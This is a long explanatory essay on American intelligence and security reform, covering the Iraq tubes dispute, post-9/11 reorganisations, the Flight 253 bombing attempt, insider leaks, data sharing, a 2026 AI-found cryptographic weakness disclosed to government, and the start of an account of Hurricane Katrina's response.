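The dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes took place within the normal intelligence process, and the agencies with the better argument lost. In 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength tubes. The CIA thought they were for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas rapidly to separate out the form needed for a bomb. The Energy Department, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely for artillery rockets.

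The tubes would have made poor centrifuges. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of them to make one bomb a year. The order was large enough for at least 100,000, and the Energy Department pointed out that no country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run so many. The tubes also had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to international inspectors in 1996.

The CIA was more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges because an Army intelligence centre that specialised in conventional weapons considered them a poor choice for rockets. But the centre's rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's existing rocket, which the Energy Department had published in August 2001. The analysts said they had never received the department's report. A CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency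 rejected the idea in September 2002 because it had already decided what the tubes were for.

When the agencies met to agree on the October estimate, the NSA and the agency that analyses satellite images sided with the CIA and DIA. The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, leaving four agencies against two. But the NSA specialised in intercepted messages and the other agency in images, and neither had special knowledge of centrifuges. The CIA told senior policymakers about the disagreement, but also said that the rocket explanation was probably an Iraqi "cover story". After the war, investigators concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

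The Energy Department wrongly agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly because of reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The reports about Niger turned out to be based on forged documents. Only the State Department's bureau dissented from the main nuclear judgement. Always believing the dissenters would therefore not have worked well either. The process lacked a way to give more weight to the agency that knew most about the question.

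### What the agencies got wrong on their own

The WMD Commission concluded that the estimate's main judgements about Iraq's weapons "were all wrong". It blamed poor collection, weak checks on sources and analysts who relied too much on assumptions. The analysts had underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before the 1991 Gulf War and did not want to do so again. They came to require proof that Iraq had no weapons, and some took a failed search as a sign that the Iraqis had hidden them well.

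Bypassing the analysts explains only part of the failure. Feith's staff did not write the weapons estimate, and stopping their briefing would not have corrected it. The mistaken nuclear judgement would have remained even if the agencies had handled Curveball perfectly.

The Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions, and the analysts denied that it had. Subtler influence is still possible, since people may not notice that they examine a welcome conclusion less carefully. The Commission also had no authority to investigate how policymakers had used the intelligence, so its finding does not clear them of exaggerating it.

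### Why checking and sharing can conflict

To judge a report, readers need to know something about its source, such as how he learned the information and whether he has lied before. But those details could identify him to his own government, so agencies often share what a source says and withhold most of what they know about him. As a result, some readers see the claim but not the reasons to doubt it.

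Hiding sources also makes it harder to tell whether two reports support each other. Suppose an analyst thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that a particular report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One such report should raise her confidence to 75%, and a second from an independent source should raise it to 90%. If both come from the same man, the second may add nothing, in which case she should stay at 75%. But if the agencies conceal their sources, she may not know that the reports share one.

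An urgent warning may be useless by the time anyone has confirmed it. A sensible compromise is to send an urgent report to specialists and decision-makers at the same time, stating plainly what is still unverified. In London, however, the prime minister heard about the new source while the specialists could not read the report.

A reliable way to withdraw false reports would also have helped, and would not have slowed the sharing of true ones. When Defense HUMINT declared the exile group's source a fabricator in 2002, it sent a separate notice and left his original report unchanged, so analysts had to remember the notice and recognise that the report was his. Defense HUMINT has since begun reissuing fabricators' reports with the warning attached.

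## What the reorganisations after September 11 achieved

Congress responded to September 11 with two large reorganisations. In 2002 it merged agencies from across the government into the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). In 2004, after intelligence errors about Iraq added to the pressure for reform, it created a Director of National Intelligence to lead the intelligence agencies and a National Counterterrorism Center to combine what they knew about terrorism. The failures of these bodies are much easier to show than what they prevented.

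### Twenty-two agencies in one department

Before 2003, a traveller landing in New York might meet an immigration inspector from the Justice Department, a customs inspector from the Treasury and a plant inspector from the Agriculture Department. President George W. Bush at first relied on a White House coordinator and opposed creating a new department, but he changed his mind in June 2002. The new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) combined 22 agencies with roughly 180,000 employees, and most of the agencies moved into it in March 2003. They included the Customs Service, the Coast Guard, the Secret Service, the airport security agency and the disaster relief agency FEMA. FEMA's place in the department became controversial after Hurricane Katrina. Supporters of the reorganisation expected a single secretary to settle disputes that had previously required the president.

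The three inspectors now work for one border agency, which is probably the merger's clearest success. But the FBI and the CIA stayed outside DHS, so the merger did not fix the poor coordination between them that had helped Mihdhar and Hazmi avoid detection. The 2002 law also gave DHS the job of combining intelligence on threats to the country, but in January 2003 Bush gave much of that job to the forerunner of the National Counterterrorism Center, a new centre under the head of the CIA.

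The merged agencies also kept their earlier missions, according to *Failure to Protect* (2026), a report by the Democrats on the Senate Homeland Security Committee. The Coast Guard still rescues sailors, for example, and the Secret Service still pursues counterfeiters. Congress split the old immigration service among three parts of DHS, which created new organisational boundaries. In 2003 Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), put the merger on its list of high-risk government programmes, and parts of the department's management were still on the list twenty years later.

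### A director with limited powers

Before 2004 the head of the CIA also led the other intelligence agencies in name, but about 80% of the intelligence budget went to bodies inside the Defense Department, such as the NSA. The 9/11 Commission wanted a separate director with real control over money and senior appointments.

Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and Duncan Hunter, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, resisted the idea. General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote to Hunter in support of keeping the military agencies' budgets under the secretary of defense. They argued that troops in battle depend on satellites and intercepts, which a director outside the Pentagon might divert. This was a serious concern during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, though the Pentagon and Hunter's committee also stood to lose authority. Hunter helped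 hold up the bill until its sponsors added a clause requiring the president to respect department heads' existing legal responsibilities. The clause gave every department a legal argument against the director's orders.

| | What the director received | The limit |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Draws up the national intelligence budget | The secretary of defense keeps a separate budget for military intelligence |
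| Moving money | Can take less than $150 million a year from an agency, and less than 5% of its national intelligence funds | Anything more needs the department head's consent |
| Moving staff | Can transfer up to 100 people to a new intelligence centre in its first year | Other transfers last at most two years and follow procedures agreed with the departments |
| Appointments | Recommends a CIA director and can object to candidates for several other posts | Cannot dismiss the agencies' heads |

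For an agency with $10 billion, the most the director could move without consent would be about 1.5% of its budget.

The director also sets priorities for collecting intelligence and oversees the president's daily briefing, but runs no operations. In *Gradually, and Then Suddenly*, a critical history of the office, Curlee and Feinberg (2026) attribute much of its weakness to losing a dispute with the CIA. Dennis Blair, who became director in 2009, tried to choose the senior American intelligence officer in each foreign country, a role that traditionally belonged to the CIA's station chiefs. The CIA won, which Curlee and Feinberg believe gave other agencies less reason to fear the director. They give the office modest credit for common standards of analysis, including an agreed vocabulary for probabilities, which made different agencies' reports easier to compare.

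The National Counterterrorism Center is part of the director's office and brings together analysts from many agencies. The 2004 act made it the government's primary organisation for analysing and integrating intelligence on terrorism, apart from purely domestic cases. It can also plan counterterrorism across the government and assign tasks to agencies, but it cannot direct their operations.

### The bomb on Flight 253

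On December 25, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to detonate a bomb hidden in his underwear as Northwest Airlines Flight 253 from Amsterdam approached Detroit with nearly 300 people on board. The device caught fire without exploding, and passengers and crew overpowered him.

Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up Northwest Airlines Flight 253 on 25 December 2009. Five weeks earlier, his father had visited the American embassy in Abuja, Nigeria, to warn that his son might have joined extremists in Yemen. Intelligence agencies also had reports that partly identified Abdulmutallab. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists 14 points at which the government failed to use this information.

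Embassy staff recommended putting Abdulmutallab on the no-fly list. But a consular officer missed his valid American visa, which a search allowing for variant spellings would probably have found. Officials at CIA headquarters and the National Counterterrorism Center decided that the evidence justified adding him to a general database of people with possible terrorist links, but not to any watchlist. That database held about 550,000 names at the time, and the no-fly list about 4,000.

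Nobody then added to his file. The center's watchlisting office processed the information it received and did not normally look for more. One CIA office searched for his name too narrowly to find the key reports, and the CIA did not distribute another important report until after the attempted bombing. An FBI analyst could not open relevant reports in the FBI's own systems because her computer profile was misconfigured. Analysts at the CIA, the NSA and the center were also focused on what al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch might do inside Yemen.

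Blair said this was a failure to understand intelligence, not a failure to collect or share it as in 2001. The former leaders of the 9/11 Commission, Thomas Kean and Lee Hamilton, agreed, according to ASIS International's *9-11 Commission Co-Chairs* (2010). Two Republican members of the Senate committee, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, disagreed, and thought some of the failings were the same ones investigators had found after September 11.

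The committee's list mostly supports Blair. Only three of the 14 points are clearly about reports that did not reach someone who needed them: the delayed CIA report, uneven distribution within the CIA and the FBI analyst's faulty access. More of the points concern people who could have found the reports but did not search for them or connect them. The senators had a stronger case about responsibility. The center told the committee that "no one entity" had sole responsibility for connecting the facts, although Congress had created the center largely for that purpose.

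The CIA and the center both had access to all the relevant reports, so the government had the kind of backup Landau recommended. But their failures were not independent, because both were concentrating on Yemen and each could assume the other was following minor leads.

The committee acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight. Officials had told it that these reports were among thousands and that other threats had seemed more pressing. The center later set up teams to pursue obscure leads, and the government loosened its standards for watchlisting. The Associated Press reported that the no-fly list had grown to about 21,000 names by early 2012. A longer list is more likely to include someone like Abdulmutallab, but it is also likely to include more people who pose no threat.

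### Task forces and fusion centres

The FBI's joint terrorism task forces put local detectives and officers from other federal agencies under FBI supervision and give them access to FBI files. The FBI had 35 of them before September 11 and now has about 200. Members no longer have to wait for another agency to send them a report, but they can still disagree about whose case it is.

In January 2009 the San Diego task force asked its Washington counterpart to look into Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who had been writing to Anwar al-Awlaki, a radical preacher in Yemen. A later review led by William Webster, a former FBI director, found that the Washington task force had assigned the inquiry to a Defense Department investigator, who waited until the last day of a 90-day deadline and then spent about four hours on it. He did not interview Hasan. The San Diego task force thought the inquiry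 inadequate but did not take the matter to senior officials. That November Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas.

States and cities run fusion centres with federal money and some DHS staff. The centres collect information from police and other local bodies and share it with each other and the federal government. In October 2012 a Senate investigations subcommittee published a highly critical bipartisan review, *Federal Support for and Involvement in State and Local Fusion Centers*. Its investigators examined 610 reports that DHS officers at the centres had drafted over 13 months in 2009 and 2010. DHS reviewers had cancelled 188 of them, and only 94 of the 386 unclassified reports that DHS published had any connection with terrorism. The subcommittee found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to disrupt an active plot.

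A 2012 Senate subcommittee report called the intelligence from state and local fusion centres "oftentimes shoddy, rarely timely", in a passage quoted by the Charity & Security Network. One centre had reported on a Muslim group's list of recommended books. Department of Homeland Security (DHS) officers had received at most five days' training in writing such reports, according to ASIS International's *Problems at Fusion Centers Tied to Poor Training* (2012). DHS could not say how much the programme had cost, and its estimates of federal spending ranged from less than $300 million to $1.4 billion.

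DHS replied that the review was outdated and inaccurate, and ignored what local governments gained from working with federal intelligence officials, Security Magazine reported. The subcommittee's parent committee also disagreed with the review, and credited the centres with a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases". Dansky (2012), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, objected to that defence.

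DHS had a reasonable objection to the sample, which covered only reports sent to Washington. A centre could help a city's police by passing federal warnings to them and still add nothing to this count. But DHS had publicly promoted the centres as a major part of its counterterrorism strategy, so it was fair to ask what intelligence they had produced.

### Auditors and congressional committees

GAO added the sharing of information on terrorism to its high-risk list in 2005 and removed it in 2017, after concluding that agencies had shown enough leadership, planning and measurable progress. The removal is evidence that the government now manages sharing better, but it does not show whether analysts will recognise another attacker like Abdulmutallab. In 2013 GAO also examined 37 task forces, fusion centres and similar bodies in eight urban areas and found dozens of overlaps in their analytical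 work. It found that agencies were not holding these bodies accountable for coordinating with each other.

Congress changed its own structure much less than it changed the agencies. The 9/11 Commission learned that 88 committees and subcommittees had some authority over DHS, and recommended one main oversight committee in each chamber. Both chambers named a main committee, but other committees kept important parts of the work, including much of the oversight of the Coast Guard and transport security. Later counts of the committees and subcommittees with authority over DHS exceeded 100. A committee chairman who gives up an agency loses influence over its budget, and interest groups have one less reason to seek him out. This loss is similar to a bureau's loss of territory in Downs's account.

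DHS has so many overseers that its officials spend a great deal of time preparing testimony and may receive conflicting instructions. Having many overseers also does not guarantee close scrutiny. The fusion centre review criticised both chambers for missing some of the worst problems despite numerous hearings, briefings and visits, according to POGO's *Senate Report Silent on Fusion Center Reliance on Contractors*.

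### Why the absence of large attacks proves little

No terrorist attack in the United States since September 11 has come close to it in scale. The think tank New America counted 107 people killed there by jihadist terrorists in the twenty years after the attacks, most of them by attackers who had no direct help from a foreign group.

Agencies have also handed over leads that they might once have kept. In September 2009 American intelligence learned of emails in which Najibullah Zazi, who lived in Colorado, asked an al-Qaeda contact about making explosives. The FBI received the lead in time to follow him to New York, and he later admitted planning to bomb the subway. A similar handoff had failed in 2000. Even so, New York police detectives making their own inquiries showed Zazi's photograph to an imam, who warned Zazi.

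The long period without a large attack is weaker evidence that the reorganisations worked than it seems, because such attacks were always rare. If they came once every 25 years on average, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in 25 years even if nothing had improved. If they came once every ten years on average, the chance would be only 8%, and the absence of attacks would be good evidence that something had changed. One attack on that scale is too few to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

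Even if the country became safer, the reorganisations were only one of many changes that could explain it. Airlines fitted stronger cockpit doors, American forces drove al-Qaeda out of its Afghan bases, the FBI moved thousands of staff to counterterrorism and the NSA collected far more intelligence. *Building on Clues*, a 2010 study of 86 plots by Kevin Strom and colleagues, found that observations by police officers or the public had exposed more than 80% of those that failed. This suggests that ordinary vigilance played a large role, although better links between agencies may have helped the police to act on what they noticed.

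### Cuts and reversals in 2025 and 2026

The director's office had about 2,000 staff when Tulsi Gabbard, the first director of President Trump's second term, announced plans to cut that number by 40%. Bill Pulte, a housing official with no national security experience, became acting director in June 2026 and claimed a further cut of about 30%. If both figures were right, about 840 people remained. The Record's *Senate confirms Clayton as intel chief after delays* (2026) also puts the total at probably under 1,000. But Lillis, Holmes and colleagues, in *Trump's new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil*, could not confirm either percentage, and their sources said that many of the people Pulte described as fired had returned to the agencies that had lent them.

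There was a reasonable case for a smaller office. Members of both parties thought it had grown too large, and Republicans argued that Congress had intended it to be lean. Mike Casey, a former head of its counterintelligence centre, agreed that some parts were too big but objected that the government had fired people without rethinking what the office was for. Pulte also dismissed at least 21 career staff from the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments like the 2002 estimate on Iraq. The turmoil made it harder for the office to recruit the officers it depends on from other agencies.

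The cuts coincided with a dispute over political control. In May 2025 Gabbard removed the council's acting chair after it found that the Venezuelan government had not directed a gang to enter the United States. The finding undercut the administration's case in court. Curlee and Feinberg see the removal as a sign that an office too weak to coordinate the agencies can still put pressure on analysts. Distrust of Pulte, whose appointment Democrats objected to, also contributed to Congress letting Section 702 of FISA lapse. That section had allowed agencies to collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants.

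In practice, officials returned to an older arrangement in which the CIA director was the president's main intelligence adviser. Lillis and colleagues reported that John Ratcliffe effectively held that role by July 2026, and that Pulte deferred to him after a shouting match over how much to redact from documents on the 2020 election.

Jay Clayton, a former federal prosecutor, became director in August 2026. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) reports that he has since tried to restore the office's traditional work of coordinating the 18 agencies. By November he was asking for the return of some of the officers Pulte had sent back, according to *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* (Lynch, 2026), which cites an NBC News report.

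The National Counterterrorism Center once had more than 1,000 staff. In June 2026 Pulte reportedly asked for a list of about 300 people there who might lose their jobs, but that month's cuts seemed to have largely spared the center, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In November Trump nominated Joseph Weirsky to succeed Joseph Kent as director, and the Senate Intelligence Committee scheduled a hearing for November 18 (Legis1, *Counterterrorism Chief Nominee To Be Vetted In Senate Hearing*, 2026).

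The Senate committee's Democrats count more than 1,300 departures from DHS among staff who worked on preventing or responding to terrorism. They say the Justice Department, including the FBI, lost more than 15,000 employees of all kinds, and that the administration moved other officers from security work to immigration enforcement. CISA, DHS's cyber agency, was rebuilding after cuts and had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director when Trump nominated one in November, according to *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

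The Democrats conclude that the changes have made Americans less safe. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism scholar, told the House Intelligence Committee in May 2026 that the security structure built after September 11 was "either diminishing, being dismantled or falling into disrepair". Both are informed judgments about capacity, the first from the administration's political opponents, and neither measures how many plots the government now misses. A year or two without a large attack would not show that the cuts were harmless, just as the previous two decades did not show that the reforms had worked.

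## Restricting secrets or sharing them

Most of the reforms after September 11 gave more people access to more secrets. This made it more likely that someone would connect two related reports, but also that someone would leak one. Since the 1990s, American policy has alternated between sharing secrets more widely and restricting them, usually in response to the latest disaster.

### The arithmetic of a leak

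Suppose each person who can read a secret has a probability p of leaking it in a given year, and that readers act independently. All n of them keep the secret with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1 in 100,000, the results are:

| Readers | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5% |
| 5,000 | 5% |
| 50,000 | 39% |
| 500,000 | 99% |

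Better vetting would not easily offset this growth. To keep the risk at 0.5% with 500,000 readers, each would have to be a thousand times more reliable than one of the original 500.

Another reader has some chance, q, of supplying the missing connection. While the group is small, adding her raises the risk of a leak by about p, so she should see the secret if q times the harm she could prevent exceeds p times the harm from a leak. If p is one in 100,000 and the attack would be ten times as harmful as the leak, she should see it if q is more than one in a million. An analyst working on the same terrorist network easily meets that threshold, while a payroll clerk probably doesn't. For many people in between, nobody knows whether q is one in ten thousand or one in ten million.

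Governments can roughly estimate p by dividing the number of leakers they catch by the number of people with access, although this misses those never caught. They have no similar count for q, because missed connections usually come to light only after a disaster. A reader's value also depends on what else she has read, which the owner of the secret may not know. In the invented case of Halden Marine, the spy's report was valuable to a customs officer only because of a file in her own office.

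The formula also leaves out the size of the leak. Someone who can search a whole database can leak all of it, so broad access increases both the number of possible leakers and the damage each can do.

### Ames and Hanssen

Restricting a secret to a few readers does not protect it if one of them is a spy. Aldrich Ames ran the counterintelligence branch of the CIA's Soviet division, and he could read the files on its Soviet sources because his job was to protect those operations. In 1985 he began selling the sources' names to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, and at least ten of the sources were executed.

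The FBI did not arrest Ames until 1994, partly because the FBI and the CIA failed to combine what they knew. FBI surveillance teams had seen him meeting a Soviet diplomat. The CIA had approved the meetings but did not press him when he stopped reporting on them, and it later learned that he had paid $540,000 in cash for a house. Congress responded to this betrayal from inside a restricted group by requiring agencies to tell the FBI immediately of any sign that secrets might have reached a foreign power. It also required employees with access to secrets to let investigators examine their finances.

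Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in February 2001. He worked in Soviet counterintelligence but also searched the FBI's computerised case files for material outside his duties, and typed in his own name to see whether anyone suspected him. The system recorded these searches, but nobody reviewed the records. The FBI had never given him a polygraph test. After his arrest, it created a security division and expanded polygraph testing and financial checks.

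Within months of Robert Hanssen's arrest for spying, the September 11 attacks pushed the FBI towards sharing more, and managers removed some restrictions on its case files to help the investigation. William Webster, who was reviewing the FBI's security because of the Hanssen case, criticised the managers in 2002 for not consulting their security staff first.

### Manning, Snowden and Teixeira

The 2004 intelligence reform law called for an "information sharing environment" covering terrorism. In 2009 the Director of National Intelligence told intelligence agencies they had a "responsibility to provide" what they collected. The State Department had meanwhile made many of its diplomatic cables available on the Pentagon's secret-level network, which about half a million people could use.

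In 2010, Chelsea Manning, a 22-year-old Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave more than 700,000 documents to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked material. They included about 250,000 diplomatic cables. Her work concerned armed groups near Baghdad, but the first cable she leaked was about a banking dispute in Iceland.

The State Department cut the network's access to its cable database, so people who had been using the cables properly lost them too. The Pentagon stopped most computers on the network from copying files to discs or drives, but exempted about 12% because commanders said they needed to copy files. In October 2011 President Obama ordered agencies to set up programmes to detect insiders who might leak. Defense Secretary Robert Gates had judged the consequences for foreign policy "fairly modest", so the reaction may have been stronger than the damage justified.

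Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA in Hawaii, had unusually wide access because he administered computer systems and moved files between them. In 2013 he gave journalists documents showing, among other things, that the agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls. The NSA announced that two people would have to approve sensitive actions by administrators, and that it would cut the number of administrators by 90%. In 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had not fully carried out its new safeguards. The agency could not show how far it had reduced the number of people with special access, because it had no reliable earlier count.

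Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015. People who welcome that change may think Edward Snowden's leak did some good, so even the harm from a leak is open to dispute.

Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, held a top-secret clearance for his job maintaining an intelligence unit's computer networks. In 2022 and 2023 he posted secret documents, many of them about the war in Ukraine, to an online chat group. The Air Force found that his supervisors had caught him looking at intelligence he did not need, and that some had failed to report it fully. His unit had also encouraged technical staff to attend intelligence briefings so they would understand the purpose of their work. The Pentagon then told units to plan for equipment that detects phones in secure rooms and to appoint officers to track top-secret documents.

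Manning had her access mainly because agencies wanted analysts to share more, while Snowden and Teixeira had theirs because they maintained computer systems. Stricter need-to-know rules for analysts would not have stopped either man unless the systems had also hidden their contents from maintenance staff.

### Ways to soften the trade-off

An agency can share a report's contents without revealing their source. American intelligence officers call this a tearline, after the line on the page that separates the sensitive details above it from the text that can be shared below. Police could read below the line that a group plans to attack a port, without learning that the warning came from the leader's driver. However, readers then cannot judge the source, which was the difficulty with Curveball.

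A searchable index shows that a record exists without revealing its contents. The foreign intelligence service could enter "Halden Marine" in an index, and a customs officer who searched for the name would see only whom to call. The 2009 directive required the intelligence agencies to make most of their reports discoverable this way, with exemptions for especially sensitive material. But an index does not help if nobody searches it or if the searcher uses the wrong spelling. A match also tells the customs officer that the intelligence service is interested in the firm, which may itself be sensitive.

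Under role-based access, software lets people see information according to their job and current assignment, and removes that access when the assignment ends. Such a rule might have prevented Manning from opening the Icelandic cable. It works less well for an unexpected reader who could make the connection, because nobody writing the rule would have foreseen that she needed access.

Audit logs record who opened what, so an agency can give more people access and look for misuse. They also help reconstruct a case. After Teixeira's documents became public, records showed that he had searched a classified system for the word "leak". But audit logs did not first expose any of these five people. The FBI identified Hanssen by buying a Russian file on him, and an acquaintance reported Manning.

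One reason is that leakers are rare. Suppose 500,000 people use a system and five of them are leakers, as the earlier value of p implies. A program that flags 90% of leakers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce about 5,000 alerts, of which four or five would be correct. Investigators would have to clear more than a thousand innocent people for each leaker they found.

Governments have also limited originator control, under which an analyst may wait days for permission to pass on a report, or get no answer. Before 2010, American agencies generally needed the originator's consent to pass on another agency's secrets, even those with no special marking. Under an order that Obama signed in December 2009, an agency may now pass a secret to another agency that meets the security requirements unless the originator has marked it as requiring consent. The originator therefore still controls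 the most sensitive reports.

Originator control can protect people as well as sources. After September 11, Canada's federal police gave American officials files that wrongly described Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, as an Islamic extremist suspected of links to al-Qaeda. Some officers believed that the usual limits on how recipients could use shared information no longer applied. In 2002 the United States sent Arar to Syria, where jailers tortured him. A Canadian commission concluded in 2006 that the Americans had very likely relied on the inaccurate information in deciding to send him there.

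There is little public evidence on how well any of these techniques works. Agencies can count searches and shared reports, but those figures do not measure how many plots the sharing exposed. The failure to stop Abdulmutallab suggests that access alone is not enough, since the analysts who missed him already had access to the reports.

### Pooling data on citizens

Agencies hold tax returns, medical claims and benefit records as well as intelligence, and some barriers between agencies exist to protect the people those records describe. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars a federal agency from disclosing someone's records without consent, though it has many exceptions. People give the tax authority their address to pay tax, and some may stop filing returns if immigration officers can use it to find them. Pooling records also lets an error in one agency's file spread to the others, and a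 single thief could steal far more.

On March 20, 2025, President Trump signed an order on "eliminating information silos". It directed agency heads to give designated federal officials full access to unclassified records and to remove rules that hindered sharing, as far as the law allowed. It also called for "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money. The order's stated purpose was to find waste and fraud. Sharing can help with this, for example when an agency checks payments against a list of people who have died. But civil liberties groups objected that officials could use the combined data for surveillance or immigration enforcement.

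Courts have not settled how far such sharing can go. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, see Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. That November a federal judge blocked the tax authority from sharing addresses with immigration officers, after it had handed over about 47,000 addresses.

The order did not open classified files to more analysts, so it did little about the kind of stovepiping that preceded September 11.

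### The cryptographic findings of 2026

In late 2026, American and British authorities urged organisations to replace some of their encryption without telling them what was wrong with it. The encryption that protects online banking and private messages depends on mathematical problems that are extremely hard to solve. In a joint statement, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies reported the weaknesses to the US government.

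*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that discussions about AI code-breaking work began in the summer and stayed secret for months. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. The government asked the companies doing it to pause. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post based on unnamed sources, says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all did so, Anthropic from October and Google in November. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied.

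On December 2 the NSA told the operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. It advised them to list the encryption they use, assess the risks and replace the most vulnerable parts first. In a joint statement that day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Neither announcement identified which encryption methods were affected.

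Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms. He said questions about why the details were secret were "for NSA", which is roughly how originator control works between allies. The British agency kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew the details, planned to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

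There was a good case for secrecy. A company can often update its software to fix a flaw before anyone publishes the flaw, but a weakness in the mathematics means replacing the method wherever people use it, including in devices that are hard to update. Naming the method would also tell hostile governments where to direct their own AI models. And defenders could start moving to the new standards without knowing the details, much as police can act on the text below a tearline.

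The details still mattered for deciding what to replace first. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, concluded from the wording of the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used family of methods, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He suggested in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) that RSA, an older method, might be acceptable for a while. But the head of Cloudflare, an internet company that had received a secret briefing, advised people to assume that RSA was affected too, according to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). A bank with thousands of systems could not tell which advice to follow. If Valsorda was right, foreign codebreakers could also have found the same clue in the guidance on the day it appeared.

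Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argued that the secrecy left the public with fragments of information and risked a rushed, disruptive migration. As he understood it, the experts who knew the details had promised not to discuss them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, might have been a more trusted guide than an agency that also breaks codes. But in its December 3 statement (NIST, 2026), it named no vulnerable algorithm, expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster.

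The week's mixed messages confused even cybersecurity experts, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the companies and the government issued coordinated statements on December 5 to calm people.

Anthropic had been more open with a separate set of results. On November 30 it published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, after showing them to several outside reviewers, according to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026). Other cryptographers could check the work, and they found no practical threat to the standards. Publishing was much less risky here because the papers did not give attackers a usable way to break into existing systems.

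Briefing more defenders in confidence is a possible compromise. Cloudflare handles a large share of web traffic, so the benefit of telling its engineers probably outweighed the added risk of a leak. The same may be true of a few dozen other companies, but not of every bank and hospital that must eventually replace its encryption.

In early December, the NSA was considering tighter restrictions, according to the Reuters report, including security clearances for AI company staff who do sensitive cryptographic work and a rule giving the agency the first look at significant findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. But his company's joint statement with Anthropic cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right,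 clearances could exclude some of the people most likely to find the next weakness before an adversary does.

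## Hurricane Katrina and the split between federal, state and local authority

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on August 29, 2005, and most of New Orleans flooded when its levees failed. *Hurricane Katrina* (2006), a report by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, put the death toll at more than 1,500. The National Hurricane Center long put it at 1,833 but revised it to 1,392 in 2023. The center attributed 520 of those deaths directly to the storm and 565 to indirect causes, and could not classify the other 307.

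The problems in the response to Hurricane Katrina arose largely between federal, state and local governments, each with its own legal powers. Officials had two days' warning from forecasters and no secret source to protect.

### How the response should have worked

American disaster response starts with the city or county. If local officials cannot cope, they turn to the governor, who can call out the state's National Guard and borrow troops and equipment from other states through the Emergency Management Assistance Compact. If the state cannot cope either, the governor asks the president for help under the federal Stafford Act. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) then passes specific requests to other departments. Officials call this a "pull" system, because the federal government waits for a state to ask before it helps.

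The National Response Plan of December 2004 divided federal work into 15 fields, such as transport and medical care. It also let the secretary of homeland security switch to a "push" system in a catastrophe, sending help before anyone asked for it.

The plan left it unclear who was in charge. The secretary could name a "principal federal official" to coordinate the response, but that person could not give orders to other agencies. A "federal coordinating officer", whom the president appointed for each affected state, had the power to direct other agencies and spend money. Michael Chertoff, the secretary in 2005, called his principal federal official a "battlefield commander", but the plan specifically ruled out that role, according to the House select committee's *A Failure of Initiative* (2006).

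FEMA could not give orders to the military. The Pentagon treated FEMA's assignments as requests, arguing that the chain of command in the Goldwater–Nichols Act included no civilian from another department. Its normal process for accepting these requests had 21 steps.

### Two days of warning

At 4 a.m. on Saturday, August 27, the National Hurricane Center forecast a direct hit on New Orleans. Governor Kathleen Blanco of Louisiana requested a federal emergency declaration that morning but did not ask for help with transport. President George W. Bush issued the declaration the same day. Mayor Ray Nagin announced a voluntary evacuation that afternoon. He made it mandatory only at 9:30 on Sunday morning, after his staff had spent hours on details they should have settled long before, according to the Senate committee's *Findings*.

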